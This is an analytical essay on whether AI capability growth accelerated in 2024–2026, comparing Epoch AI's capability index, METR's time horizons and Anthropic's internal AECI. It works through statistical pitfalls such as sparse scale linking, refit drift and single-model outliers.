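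The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration rather than a single straight line. Across them, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast. However, several upward-bending curves did about as well on individual measures, so the evidence for any particular shape of acceleration is much weaker, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

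WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. The first is that developers haven't focused their recent training on the conditions in these tasks, where models have no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. The second is that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a real break would have been hard to find.

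The shape fitted to the scores also affects the estimated date of the speed-up. Fitting joined lines puts the break in April 2024, with a 90% interval that ends in August. If reasoning models caused the speed-up, that estimate is too early, because OpenAI released the first ones on 12 September.

Joined lines probably show an earlier speed-up partly because they cannot jump. On the day o1-mini came out, Epoch AI's reasoning line was at 137.3, almost 5 points above its non-reasoning line at 132.6. Joined lines can only reach the higher level by starting to climb earlier.

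The scores of non-reasoning models suggest that some of the speed-up happened without reasoning models. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus raised the record by only 0.3 points. Over the next twelve months, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, the non-reasoning frontier rose by 11 points. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a slow year with a fast one. The slow year is uncertain, though, because GPT-4's 90% interval starts at 120.8. If its true score was that low, the frontier gained almost 6 points that year.

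Epoch AI doesn't treat "reasoning" as a clearly defined category. Over the same few months, developers began using more computing power when models answer, relying more on reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), and having models write out their reasoning. Public scores can show only roughly when the change happened, and they can't separate the effects of these three developments.

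### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the other long public series. METR fits an exponential curve to them, which assumes a constant doubling time and appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve.

METR's original paper suggested that the doubling time for time horizons may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024. Ho and colleagues note that this is a speed-up of 1.75 times, close to their own result. Their conversion between capability and time horizon allows a more direct comparison. If capability rises by s units a year, the horizon doubles every ln 2 / (3.69 × s) years. The slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 give doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months. Epoch AI's two-line fit to the time horizons shows a smaller and later change, a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

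| Analysis | Measure | Date of change | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models from 2023 on | Capability score | April 2024 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| The same, with older models | Capability score | Mid-2024 | | | About 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, joined lines | ECI | April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, separate lines | ECI | Set by type of model | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | Just over 2 |
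| METR's original paper | Time horizon | 2024 | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 4 months | 1.75 |
| Epoch AI, joined lines | Time horizon | October 2024 | | | 1.4 |

Doubling times are shorter when measured from a later starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days, or about four doublings a year, since 2024. These periods overlap, so the figures are not separate measurements of an old and a new pace, and the shortest period has the fewest models.

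The doubling time also depends on the tasks. The same release expanded METR's suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, and the new suite shortened both by about a fifth. Most of the models were the same, but the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new suite better overall, but thinks its tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

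Changes to the analysis can have the same effect when they alter some models' results more than others. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If the horizon had seemed to double four times in a year and only the final value fell by 20%, the doubling time would rise from 91 days to 99. METR adds that choices in the analysis matter more as the suite becomes saturated.

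METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The article also reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. It puts the doubling time on the earlier chart at four months, in line with the 131-day doubling time since 2023. Exponential growth means a constant doubling time, so its continuation is not evidence of a further acceleration.

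### Gains on tasks with checkable answers

The acceleration may be real but narrow. As Epoch AI points out in its April report, the three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics. Computers can check the answers in both fields, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and the labs have deliberately worked on them. Progress may not have sped up in work where success is harder to check.

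Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind in the November update. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models had to grade philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Models are clearly weaker at these tasks than at coding, but a single round of testing measures only how well they do now. Their ability to design evaluations could be low but rising faster than before. To find out, METR would have to give the same tasks to older models or to several new generations of models.

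METR has found similar exponential trends in time horizons in fields other than software, though at very different levels. It has also found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Automatic scores can therefore overstate how much usable work a model can do, but they would misstate the change of pace only if the gap between the two kinds of scoring had changed over time.

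Ho and colleagues tested a related worry, that labs tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. They compared two groups of recent benchmarks, nine on which at least one major lab had reported results and ten on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is less than three months of progress at the average rate of 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences almost as large. This is reassuring about tuning to particular tests, but it doesn't resolve the objection about checkable answers, because most of the unreported benchmarks also have answers that a computer can check.

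### A distortion that both measures may share

The index and the time horizons both began to rise faster in 2024, but their agreement adds little support for the finding if both measures have the same flaw.

The suspected flaw is that the kind of task has changed. Older benchmarks mostly ask for one short answer, while many newer ones require a long series of steps. Small improvements in accuracy per step have a larger effect on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a task of 20 independent steps 36% of the time, and at 97% per step it will complete the task 54% of the time. On a one-step task, the same improvement raises the score only from 95% to 97%. If the measures don't fully correct for this, steady improvement will look as if it has sped up once long tasks start to determine the scores.

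The public index gives each benchmark its own slope to correct for this, but the correction works only if all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve. Epoch AI's mathematics index has a similar weakness, because it joins MATH Level 5, from 2021, to much harder tests released between December 2024 and early 2025.

For time horizons, the flaw lies between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder as they get longer. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, the horizon was 6.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and 39 minutes for o1 that December. The frontier crossed most of this range in 2024, which probably explains at least some of the apparent acceleration that year.

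The easy range cannot explain the faster growth that followed, because all of it took place above that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a little less than a year later. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every 97 days. Even at 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval that Cotra quotes for Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 144 days, still much faster than every seven months.

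The index has no equally good check. Its old and new rates come largely from different tests, the old rate from older ones and the new rate from newer ones. The best evidence would come from one set of tasks wide enough to separate the models of 2023 from those of 2026. WeirdML V2 comes closest among Epoch AI's four measures. It showed steady progress, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to settle the question.

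## How a lab adds its private benchmarks to the public scale

Epoch AI's index can use only published results. In April 2026, Anthropic built a version that also uses its own unpublished results. It introduced this version in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview to check whether its models had begun to improve faster. A day later, it revised the wording so that readers would not mistake the new index for the public one. Anthropic calls its version the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. It has continued to use the index, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November 2026 system card, has a section on it.

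### What goes into the fit

The AECI uses the same kind of IRT fit as the public index. Anthropic fits it to results for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The public index covers almost as many models but only 59 benchmarks.

These results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and most of the cells are empty. Even Anthropic's own models have results on only some of the benchmarks. Claude Mythos 5 had results on 67 benchmarks when Anthropic first scored it in June 2026, and Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 on 40 in July. The fit can place a model on the scale using any subset of the benchmarks, but fewer results give a wider error bar.

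Like Epoch AI, Anthropic fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 to 130. Each time it publishes new scores, it adds the latest models and benchmarks and reruns the whole fit, which also changes the old scores. By September, Anthropic had lowered its estimate for Mythos 5 from 161.3 to 159.5. Anthropic points out that such shifts are well within its error bars, but they are still large compared with the steps between models, since 1.8 points is about seven weeks of progress at the pace Anthropic measured before Mythos Preview.

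The two indexes also treat a model's settings differently. Epoch AI keeps the best score on each benchmark across settings, while Anthropic enters each setting as a separate model. Suppose a model scores 80% on a mathematics test and 44% on a web-search test at high effort, and 70% and 50% at low effort, and that both tests have a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Epoch AI's rule combines the 80% from high effort with the 50% from low effort, so the resulting capability of about 146 describes a mixture of settings that nobody ran as one system. Anthropic's rule gives about 145 for high effort and 144 for low effort.

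### Linking the public and internal results

Anthropic fits the public and internal results together because two separate fits would produce two unrelated scales. Scores alone do not determine a scale's zero or unit, so if the two sets of results shared no models or benchmarks, you could shift or stretch the internal scale without changing any prediction. A fit with a penalty on large values would still place a public model relative to an internal one, but no test results would support that placement.

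Models or benchmarks that appear in both the public and private sets determine how to shift and stretch one scale to match the other. A shared model must have the same capability on both scales, so one shared model fixes the shift, and a second at a different capability level fixes the stretch. One shared benchmark can fix both if enough models from each set have been tested on it, because its difficulty and slope must both match.

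Anthropic describes its link to the public scale as sparse, with only a few overlapping evaluations and models. A hypothetical example shows the danger of a sparse link. Suppose three of a lab's models, P, Q and R, have taken many internal tests, which put Q 8 points and R 15 points above P. Only P has taken a public benchmark, which has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A rival company's model has only public scores, which put it at 150.

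If P scores 50% on the public benchmark, its capability is 140. But if the lab gives P better tools than the public testers gave other models, P might score 60%. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.6, P's capability would then seem to be 4 points above the benchmark's difficulty.

| Model | Capability if P scores 50% | Capability if P scores 60% |
|---|---|---|
| P | 140 | 144 |
| Q | 148 | 152 |
| R | 155 | 159 |
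| Rival | 150 | 150 |

One test result that is too high raises the scores of all three models by 4 points. Q moves from 2 points behind the rival to 2 points ahead, although neither has a new test result.

Linking the scales through more shared tests reduces the effect of such an error. With five equally weighted tests, a 4-point error in one would move the lab's models by only 0.8 points. But if the lab uses better tools on all five, the errors are all in the same direction and averaging doesn't cancel them out.

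If the internal scale is stretched by the wrong amount, the error in a model's estimated capability grows with its distance from the shared models. Suppose two shared models have true capabilities of 130 and 140, but noise raises the estimate for the second to 141. The internal scale is then stretched 10% too far, and a newer model whose true capability is 160 is estimated at 163. The newest models are usually furthest from the shared ones, so this error is largest for them.

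The error's effect on the measured pace of progress depends on which models it shifts. In the table, P, Q and R all shift by the same amount, so the gaps between them and any slope ratio based on them do not change. If only the newest model in a series were placed using internal tests, the 4 points would look like a sudden gain. Anthropic does not report how many of its internal benchmarks it has run on its older models.

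### Equal numbers do not mean equal ability

A score of 160 on the AECI does not indicate the same ability as 160 on the public ECI, and Anthropic warns that scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. The indexes share a formula and an anchor model, but they use different benchmarks and different rules for settings, and only a few results connect the internal tests to the public ones.

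Similar scores on the two indexes can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 on the public index and 162.1 on the AECI. But it was 0.9 points below Claude Fable 5 on the public index and 0.8 points above Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, on the AECI. Both gaps are much smaller than the error bars, so the indexes don't really contradict each other. Still, comparing a Claude model's AECI with another company's ECI isn't a reliable way to tell which is ahead.

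It is unclear whether any other lab publishes a similar index. Google DeepMind would be well placed to do so after its work with Epoch AI, but the paper by Ho and colleagues uses only benchmarks from Epoch AI's collection, not private DeepMind tests. The code is public, so any lab could run the method on its own results without publishing the outcome. Scores from another lab's index would be comparable with the AECI only if the two labs had enough tests or models in common.

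### From scores to a slope ratio

To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic keeps one score per model, from the setting with the highest AECI. This score reflects the model's best performance, but it tends to be too high because it is the highest of several noisy estimates. If four settings were equally good and each estimate had an independent error of about one point, the highest would be about one point too high on average. The real effect is probably smaller, because settings of the same model share most of their errors. It would still favour recent models if they come with more settings than older ones.

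Anthropic then drops every model that did not outscore all of Anthropic's earlier models. The resulting frontier includes only Anthropic's models, whereas Ho and colleagues used the frontier of the whole industry. A company that is catching up with its rivals can show a rising slope while the industry's pace stays the same. The order of release also matters. Anthropic left out Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because the earlier Mythos Preview had scored higher.

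Anthropic chooses the breakpoint itself, whereas Ho and colleagues searched for the best-fitting date. It repeats the calculation three times, with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest one. This lets it look for a change in the most recent months, which a search that leaves out the end of the record would miss. But very few models determine the later slope. With the latest of the three breakpoints, the later line has only one new model to fit.

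### The result for Mythos Preview

Anthropic found three slope ratios from the same data, ranging from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the breakpoint. All three point to faster progress, but the lowest is just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues use to call an acceleration detected, while the highest is more than twice that threshold.

The error bars on the newest score are also wide, mainly because most of the benchmarks are too easy for the model. On a test with a slope of 0.1, one extra point of capability raises the score by 2.5 percentage points near a score of 50%, but by only 0.2 near 98%. An error of one percentage point in the measured score therefore shifts the capability estimate by 0.4 points in the first case and by about 5 in the second. This is why a handful of hard tests can measure a model's capability more precisely than a hundred nearly saturated ones.

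Anthropic calculates the error bars by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Each bar covers the middle 95% of the resulting scores, so each end depends on the two or three most extreme refits. In the June 2026 fit, the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview had an AECI of 158.9, with an error bar from 156.2 to 162.8.

These bars probably understate the uncertainty. Any two samples of 80% have at least three quarters of their benchmarks in common, so the refits agree with each other more than fits to separate sets of tests would. For a simple average of independent results, statisticians can work out the effect exactly:

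spread across samples = ordinary sampling error × √((1 − 0.8) / 0.8) = half the ordinary sampling error

An IRT fit is more complicated than an average, and Anthropic doesn't mention a correction for this. If roughly the same factor applies, accurate error bars would be about twice as long. Resampling also can't reveal an error that all the benchmarks share, such as failing to test some kind of work.

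### Why one model moves the ratio so much

Suppose a lab releases a model every three months and each scores exactly 3 points more than the last, from 130 for the first to 151 for the eighth. The ninth would score 154 on the same trend. The table shows the slope ratio of two joined lines, fitted by least squares, for different scores of the ninth model.

| Score of the ninth model | Breakpoint at the eighth model | Breakpoint at the seventh | Breakpoint at the sixth |
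|---|---|---|---|
| 154 (on trend) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 156 | 1.67 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 158 | 2.33 | 1.64 | 1.42 |
| 160 | 3.00 | 1.98 | 1.64 |

In the linking example, one generous test result added 4 points. A single model that far above the trend gives a ratio anywhere from 1.4 to 2.3. The ratio also depends on which model gets the extra points. With the breakpoint at the eighth model, adding 2 points to the ninth raises the ratio from 1 to 1.67. Adding them to the fifth would only lower it to 0.88, because seven other models also determine that part of the line.

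For the latest breakpoint there is a simple formula. Let b be the old slope in points a year, d the number of points by which the new model exceeds the old line, and T the time in years since the previous model:

slope ratio = 1 + d / (b × T)

In the third row of the table, d is 4 and b × T is 3, so the ratio is 2.33. If the ninth model had come out after two months instead of three and had still been 4 points above the line, the ratio would have been 3. A given distance from the line looks like a bigger change of pace when the gap between releases is shorter.

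The formula also works roughly for Mythos Preview. A comment on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes figures from the Claude Opus 4.7 system card. The line through the eight earlier frontier models rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out about two months earlier, and the old line rises 2.3 points in that time, so the ratio is 1 + 5.8 / 2.3, or about 3.6. Anthropic's highest ratio was 4.3, but the Opus 4.7 system card came later and used a new fit, so the two need not match exactly. One model above an otherwise steady line is enough to produce most of Anthropic's ratio.

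The error bar on Mythos Preview's score affects the ratio about as much as the choice of breakpoint does. The same calculation gives a ratio of 2.4 if the true score was at the bottom of the June error bar, 2.7 points lower, and 5.3 if it was at the top.

The spread between the three ratios helps distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single high model. Suppose the invented lab had sped up from 3 points a quarter to 7 after the sixth model and kept that pace for three models. The ratios for the three breakpoints would be close together, at 2.6, 2.4 and 2.3. With a single high model at the end, the highest ratio in the table is up to 1.8 times the lowest. Anthropic's highest ratio is 2.3 times its lowest, which looks more like one high model than a change of pace sustained over several releases.

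In April, outsiders could not easily repeat the calculation because Anthropic showed the scores only as points on a chart. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values that its author, a statistical consultant, had to read off the plot. Anyone can refit the lines with those values, but only Anthropic can recalculate the scores.

### The checks Anthropic ran

Anthropic tested the slope ratio in two ways. The first was to remove whole families of benchmarks, or groups of models, and repeat the analysis. If the faster pace had disappeared without the coding tests, for example, the change would have been in coding ability rather than general capability. This check could also reveal whether a small group of models was distorting the scale for the others.

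Anthropic says the removals were meant to confirm the "relative stability" of the ratio, but this is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the size of the upward bend varied significantly when it changed the data and the method. Most likely, the bend remained but its size changed. This is decent evidence that no single odd family of tests explains the whole bend. It gives little support to any particular ratio, especially as Anthropic doesn't list the ratios it got or say what it removed each time.

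Removing families one at a time also can't detect a problem that affects all of them. If Anthropic gave its newest model a better set-up on every internal test, each reduced data set would still contain that advantage. Removing the shared models and benchmarks one by one, and recording how far the scores move, would test the sparse link more directly. Anthropic does not say whether it did this. It considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, and it kept the mix it already tracked internally.

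For the second check, called a walk-forward analysis, Anthropic went back to each earlier release date and refitted all the scores using only the data available at that time, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Early results on hard new tests can overstate a model's ability, so comparing a new score for Mythos Preview with long-settled scores for its predecessors could be unfair. If earlier models had also shown ratios of 2 or 3 on release, a high ratio for Mythos Preview would mean very little.

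This is a good test of that problem, but Anthropic explains what it was looking for without publishing the ratios for the earlier dates. The series is also too short for a strong result. There were eight earlier frontier models, and the first few have too little history before them to fit two lines. Suppose five could be tested. If the pace had never changed and Mythos Preview and those five were equally likely to stand out, Mythos Preview would still have the largest ratio one time in six.

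Neither check could show whether the faster pace would continue, because Mythos Preview was the last point in the series. Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the trend would hold for future models.

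## Telling a single jump from a lasting change of pace

Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the line through Anthropic's earlier frontier models. Anthropic might have made a one-time jump and then continued at the old pace from a higher level, or its pace might have risen permanently. The difference matters for the company's safety policy because a single jump, however large, is not a sustained rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that part of the policy's threshold for automated research is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

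### Two formulas through the same point

Let t be the date in years, k the date of the change and a + b × t the old trend line. From k onwards, the two hypotheses are:

- Jump: score = a + b × t + j
- Steeper slope: score = a + b × t + c × (t − k)

Here j is measured in points and c in points per year. After a jump, every new frontier model should score about j points above the old line. If the slope becomes steeper instead, the gap keeps growing.

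The old line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. If that was a jump, j is 5.8. If the slope changed, c depends on when it changed. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 61 days, or 0.167 years, before Mythos Preview. If the change began there, c is 5.8 / 0.167, or about 35, and the new pace is 48 points a year. If it began with Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, c is about 16 and the new pace is 29. We can't use Mythos Preview's score to choose between these three lines, because they all pass through it and their predictions differ only for later models.

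| Hypothesis | New pace in points a year | Gain over Mythos Preview after two months | After five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, then the old slope | 13.6 | 2.3 | 6 |
| Steeper slope since Opus 4.5 | 29 | 5 | 12 |
| Steeper slope since Opus 4.6 | 48 | 8 | 20 |

The jump and the gentler of the two bends differ by only 1.3 points a month. The error bar on a single score is about ±3 points or more, so telling them apart takes several months of new models.

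A jump and a lasting change of pace can also happen together, in which case the formula includes both j and c × (t − k). Repeated jumps are harder to tell from a lasting change of pace. For example, one jump of 5.8 points every year would raise the average pace to 19.4 points a year, 1.4 times the old one.

### Eight months of progress in two

In April, one interpretation of Anthropic's chart was that the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic's highest slope ratio was about 4.3, and two months multiplied by 4.3 is 8.6 months.

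Other calculations give smaller estimates. The two models appear to score about 153 and 161 on the chart, and that 8-point gain would have taken about six months at the old pace of 15.7 points a year in that fit. The later figures put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year, so it arrived about five months early. Adding the two months that had actually passed gives about seven months of progress.

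The step was large, whether it amounted to six months of progress or eight. But a single jump or a lasting faster pace would produce the same step, so the calculation can't show which one happened. The two explanations predict different amounts of progress over the next two months. If 4.3x was the new pace, Anthropic should have made another eight months of progress by early June. The analyst who proposed the interpretation thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

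### The scores that followed

Anthropic has published AECI scores for three later models that matched or passed Mythos Preview. The table gives each score, with its 95% interval where Anthropic published one. Each column comes from a separate run of the whole fit.

| Model | Release in 2026 | June fit | July fit | September fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.91 (156.19 to 162.84) | | |
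| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | On the old line | | |
| Opus 4.8 | Before 9 June | On the old line | | |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.29 (157.32 to 165.39) | | 159.46 (156.30 to 165.46) |
| Opus 5 | July | | 162.1 | 160.73 (157.35 to 167.11) |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | | | 161.98 (158.20 to 169.00) |

In the June fit, Mythos 5 scored 2.38 points higher than Mythos Preview, which came out 63 days earlier. That is a rate of 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old pace. The true gain may have been slightly larger, because Anthropic used the highest score of any Mythos Preview version.

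The close match is partly luck, given how wide the intervals are. If Mythos Preview's true score was at the top of its interval and Mythos 5's was at the bottom, the score fell by 5.5 points. In the opposite case, it rose by 9.2. Over 63 days, those changes equal a fall of 32 points a year and a rise of 53. This range overstates the uncertainty because the two scores come from the same fit and share many of their errors. Anthropic could measure the uncertainty in the gap directly by subtracting one score from the other in each of its 100 refits and reporting the spread, but it published intervals only for the separate scores.

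The June result for Mythos 5 is still evidence against the most dramatic forecast. A pace of 48 points a year would have put the model at about 167, above the top of its interval. But the result can't rule out a doubling of the pace to 29 points a year, which would have put the model at about 164, well inside the interval.

Mythos 5.1 is a better test because more time had passed. In the September fit it was 2.52 points above Mythos 5 after about three months, or roughly 10 points a year. Added to the 2.38 points from the June fit, this gives a gain of 4.9 points in the five months since Mythos Preview. The jump hypothesis predicted 6 and the gentler bend predicted 12. Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and Anthropic judged it equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at AI research, which also suggests a small step.

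The released models' scores therefore favoured a single jump over a lasting change of pace as of September, though not by a wide margin. The intervals for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each contain the other two models' scores, so even the order of the three is uncertain.

### Scores move when Anthropic reruns the fit

Refits lowered Mythos 5's score from 161.29 in June to 159.46 in September, a drop larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

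Comparing scores from different fits can produce a false result. Mythos 5.1's September score is only 0.69 points above Mythos 5's June score, so progress appears to have almost stopped over those three months. When both scores come from the September fit, the gain is 2.52 points. Opus 5's July score of 162.1 is also higher than Mythos 5.1's 161.98, but in the September fit Opus 5 is 1.25 points lower.

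Gaps between models in the same fit have changed less from one fit to the next than the scores themselves. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.8 points in July and 1.27 in September, a change of about half a point, while Opus 5's score fell by 1.4 points and Mythos 5's by 1.8. One explanation is that the whole scale shrank. Mythos 5's distance above the anchor at 130 fell by 6%, and Opus 5's by 4%. If every model's distance shrank by about 5%, the old pace of 13.6 points a year would be about 12.9 on the September scale, and the slope ratio would stay the same.

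Anthropic's estimate of the old pace has also changed between publications. The trend line up to Opus 4.6 rose 15.7 points a year in the card for Mythos Preview, but 13.6 in the card for Opus 4.7, published nine days later. A comparison of new and old paces should take both from the same fit. Otherwise, up to 2 points a year of the difference may come from the refit.

The uncertainty interval for Mythos 5's score widened from 8.1 points in June to 9.2 in September, even though Anthropic by then had results from 97 benchmarks rather than 67. This is probably because different benchmarks imply different levels of capability, so the estimate depends on which ones a refit includes.

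### Anthropic's interpretation, and three meanings of "on trend"

In June, Anthropic argued that if Mythos Preview had started a compounding acceleration, with each model's gains helping to build the next, Mythos 5 should have been even further from the old line than Mythos Preview, but it was about the same distance away. In September, Anthropic made the stronger claim that Mythos Preview was a one-time event that had raised the whole line without permanently increasing the pace.

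The June argument works against compounding growth but not against a constant, steeper slope, which Mythos 5 came too soon to test. Any compounding also had little time to affect Mythos 5, because Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview only from late February and Mythos 5 came out in June. Researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and training the next one takes time too. dprkay (2026) makes this point in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, and expects a fairly long delay before a model's help shows up in the scores. Any effect of Mythos Preview on research should be easier to see in the models of autumn 2026.

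Anthropic's wording makes its position harder to follow, because the cards use "on trend" in three ways:

- **On the old line.** The June card places Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on the line from before Mythos Preview, and notes that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 depart from it.
- **Parallel to the old line.** The same card concludes that Mythos 5 remains on the established trend. It was nearly 6 points above the old line, so this can only mean that progress had the same slope.
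- **On the line since Mythos Preview.** The September card puts Mythos 5.1 above the historical line but on roughly the trend since Mythos Preview.

The June card also describes Mythos 5 as above the historical line "with a similarly-sized jump" to Mythos Preview's. Mythos 5 scored below the roughly 167 that a second jump of 5.8 points would have produced, so this wording does not describe a second jump, which would have been strong evidence of a faster pace.

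METR used the phrase in yet another sense, to describe its own test results. After running Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, METR found the model consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. For Mythos 5.1, it reported an above-trend increase in some abilities relevant to AI research, although Anthropic found no further acceleration in the same card. METR's main evidence was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly with limited resources. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on similar tasks, so a large gain there may be weak evidence of a gain in general capability.

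### Why Opus 4.7 and 4.8 stayed on the old line

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview but scored only 1 point above the old trend line, and Opus 4.8 was on the line. At first sight, this is good evidence that the jump was confined to one model family, since a general change of pace should have raised the Opus scores too.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nine days is far too short for help from Mythos Preview to have affected Opus 4.7, apart from whatever staff had gained from the early version. By July, however, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5. The Opus family had gained most of the extra points in about three months.

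dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart of AECI scores and fit several trends to it. With the Mythos models left out, the recent pace was 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. Both can't continue for long, because the Opus models would soon pull ahead. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may have trained the newer Opus models on the output of Mythos models, a technique known as distillation, which would let the smaller family catch up. That would be a rapid gain for Opus, but it would not advance the frontier, so a trend through the Opus models alone would overstate Anthropic's new pace.

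### What the unreleased models add

Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AECI scores rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's November estimate includes unreleased models.

This does not refute the jump by itself, because METR's faster period began six months before Mythos Preview and so includes any jump. Suppose that Anthropic's models were spread evenly over the year from October 2025, that a jump of 5.8 points came halfway through, and that the slope never changed. If you fit two joined lines with the breakpoint in October, the best-fitting later slope is steeper by 1.125 times the jump, or 6.5 points a year:

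slope ratio = 1 + 6.5 / 13.6 ≈ 1.5

A single jump could thus account for about half of the rise from 1 to 1.9. The result is at the bottom of METR's interval, so a jump alone explains the central estimate poorly, but it could be the explanation under some of the alternative analyses.

The same calculation helps interpret Anthropic's own figures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that the estimated ratio was at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's small models. If these figures also cover the period since late 2025, a single jump would produce a ratio of 1.5, which would be compatible with Anthropic's description of a one-time event earlier that month. A ratio of 1.7 is harder to reconcile with that description, and 1.9 is harder still.

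Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone are consistent with a jump followed by the old pace, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. dprkay agrees that a jump alone no longer fits, and finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. The ratio is 1.69 if the steeper slope begins ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow for the delay. A jump plus a steeper slope seems the most plausible hypothesis, but it has an extra parameter, and dprkay does not test whether the better fit justifies it. dprkay also says the pattern may be noise, given the size of the error bars.

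This argument rests on only a few unreleased models. Two of them, Model 2 and Model 3 Early, share dates with released models on METR's chart and score 1.6 to 1.7 points more. At 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress, which is small compared with the intervals. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. Model 3 Early was a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026). METR judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on the NanoGPT contest and information from Anthropic.

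The choice of date for such models also matters. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2's release on 9 November. At the old pace, Anthropic gains 1.8 points in 47 days. If an analyst dated older models by their release and new ones by their first internal version, that mismatch alone would make the latest part of the line too steep.

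The steeper slope may also have begun before Mythos Preview. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates from 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's report by arguing that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025 and has been steady since. This argument is also based on the public index.

The April data are a weak test of this idea. If the pace had doubled with Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 should have been about 3 points above the old line in February. But when Anthropic moved the breakpoint from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the slope of the old line rose only from 15.5 to 15.7 points a year, so Opus 4.6 was probably close to that line. A 3-point error in its score would not be unusual, though, so the break could still have come in 2025.

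Scores from more models will make it possible to distinguish these hypotheses. At 29 points a year, the frontier would gain almost 8 points more in six months than at 13.6. A gap that large would be visible in a single fit even with the present error bars, if Anthropic publishes the older models' scores from the same fit.

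## Internal measures of research speed

Capability scores measure the models a lab's research produces, so faster research may take months to affect the scores. Labs can also study the research itself by asking staff how much AI helps them, giving models research tasks, testing models on problems the lab's engineers have already solved, or measuring how much code AI writes. Anthropic has published figures from all four methods.

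### Staff surveys and the 4× figure

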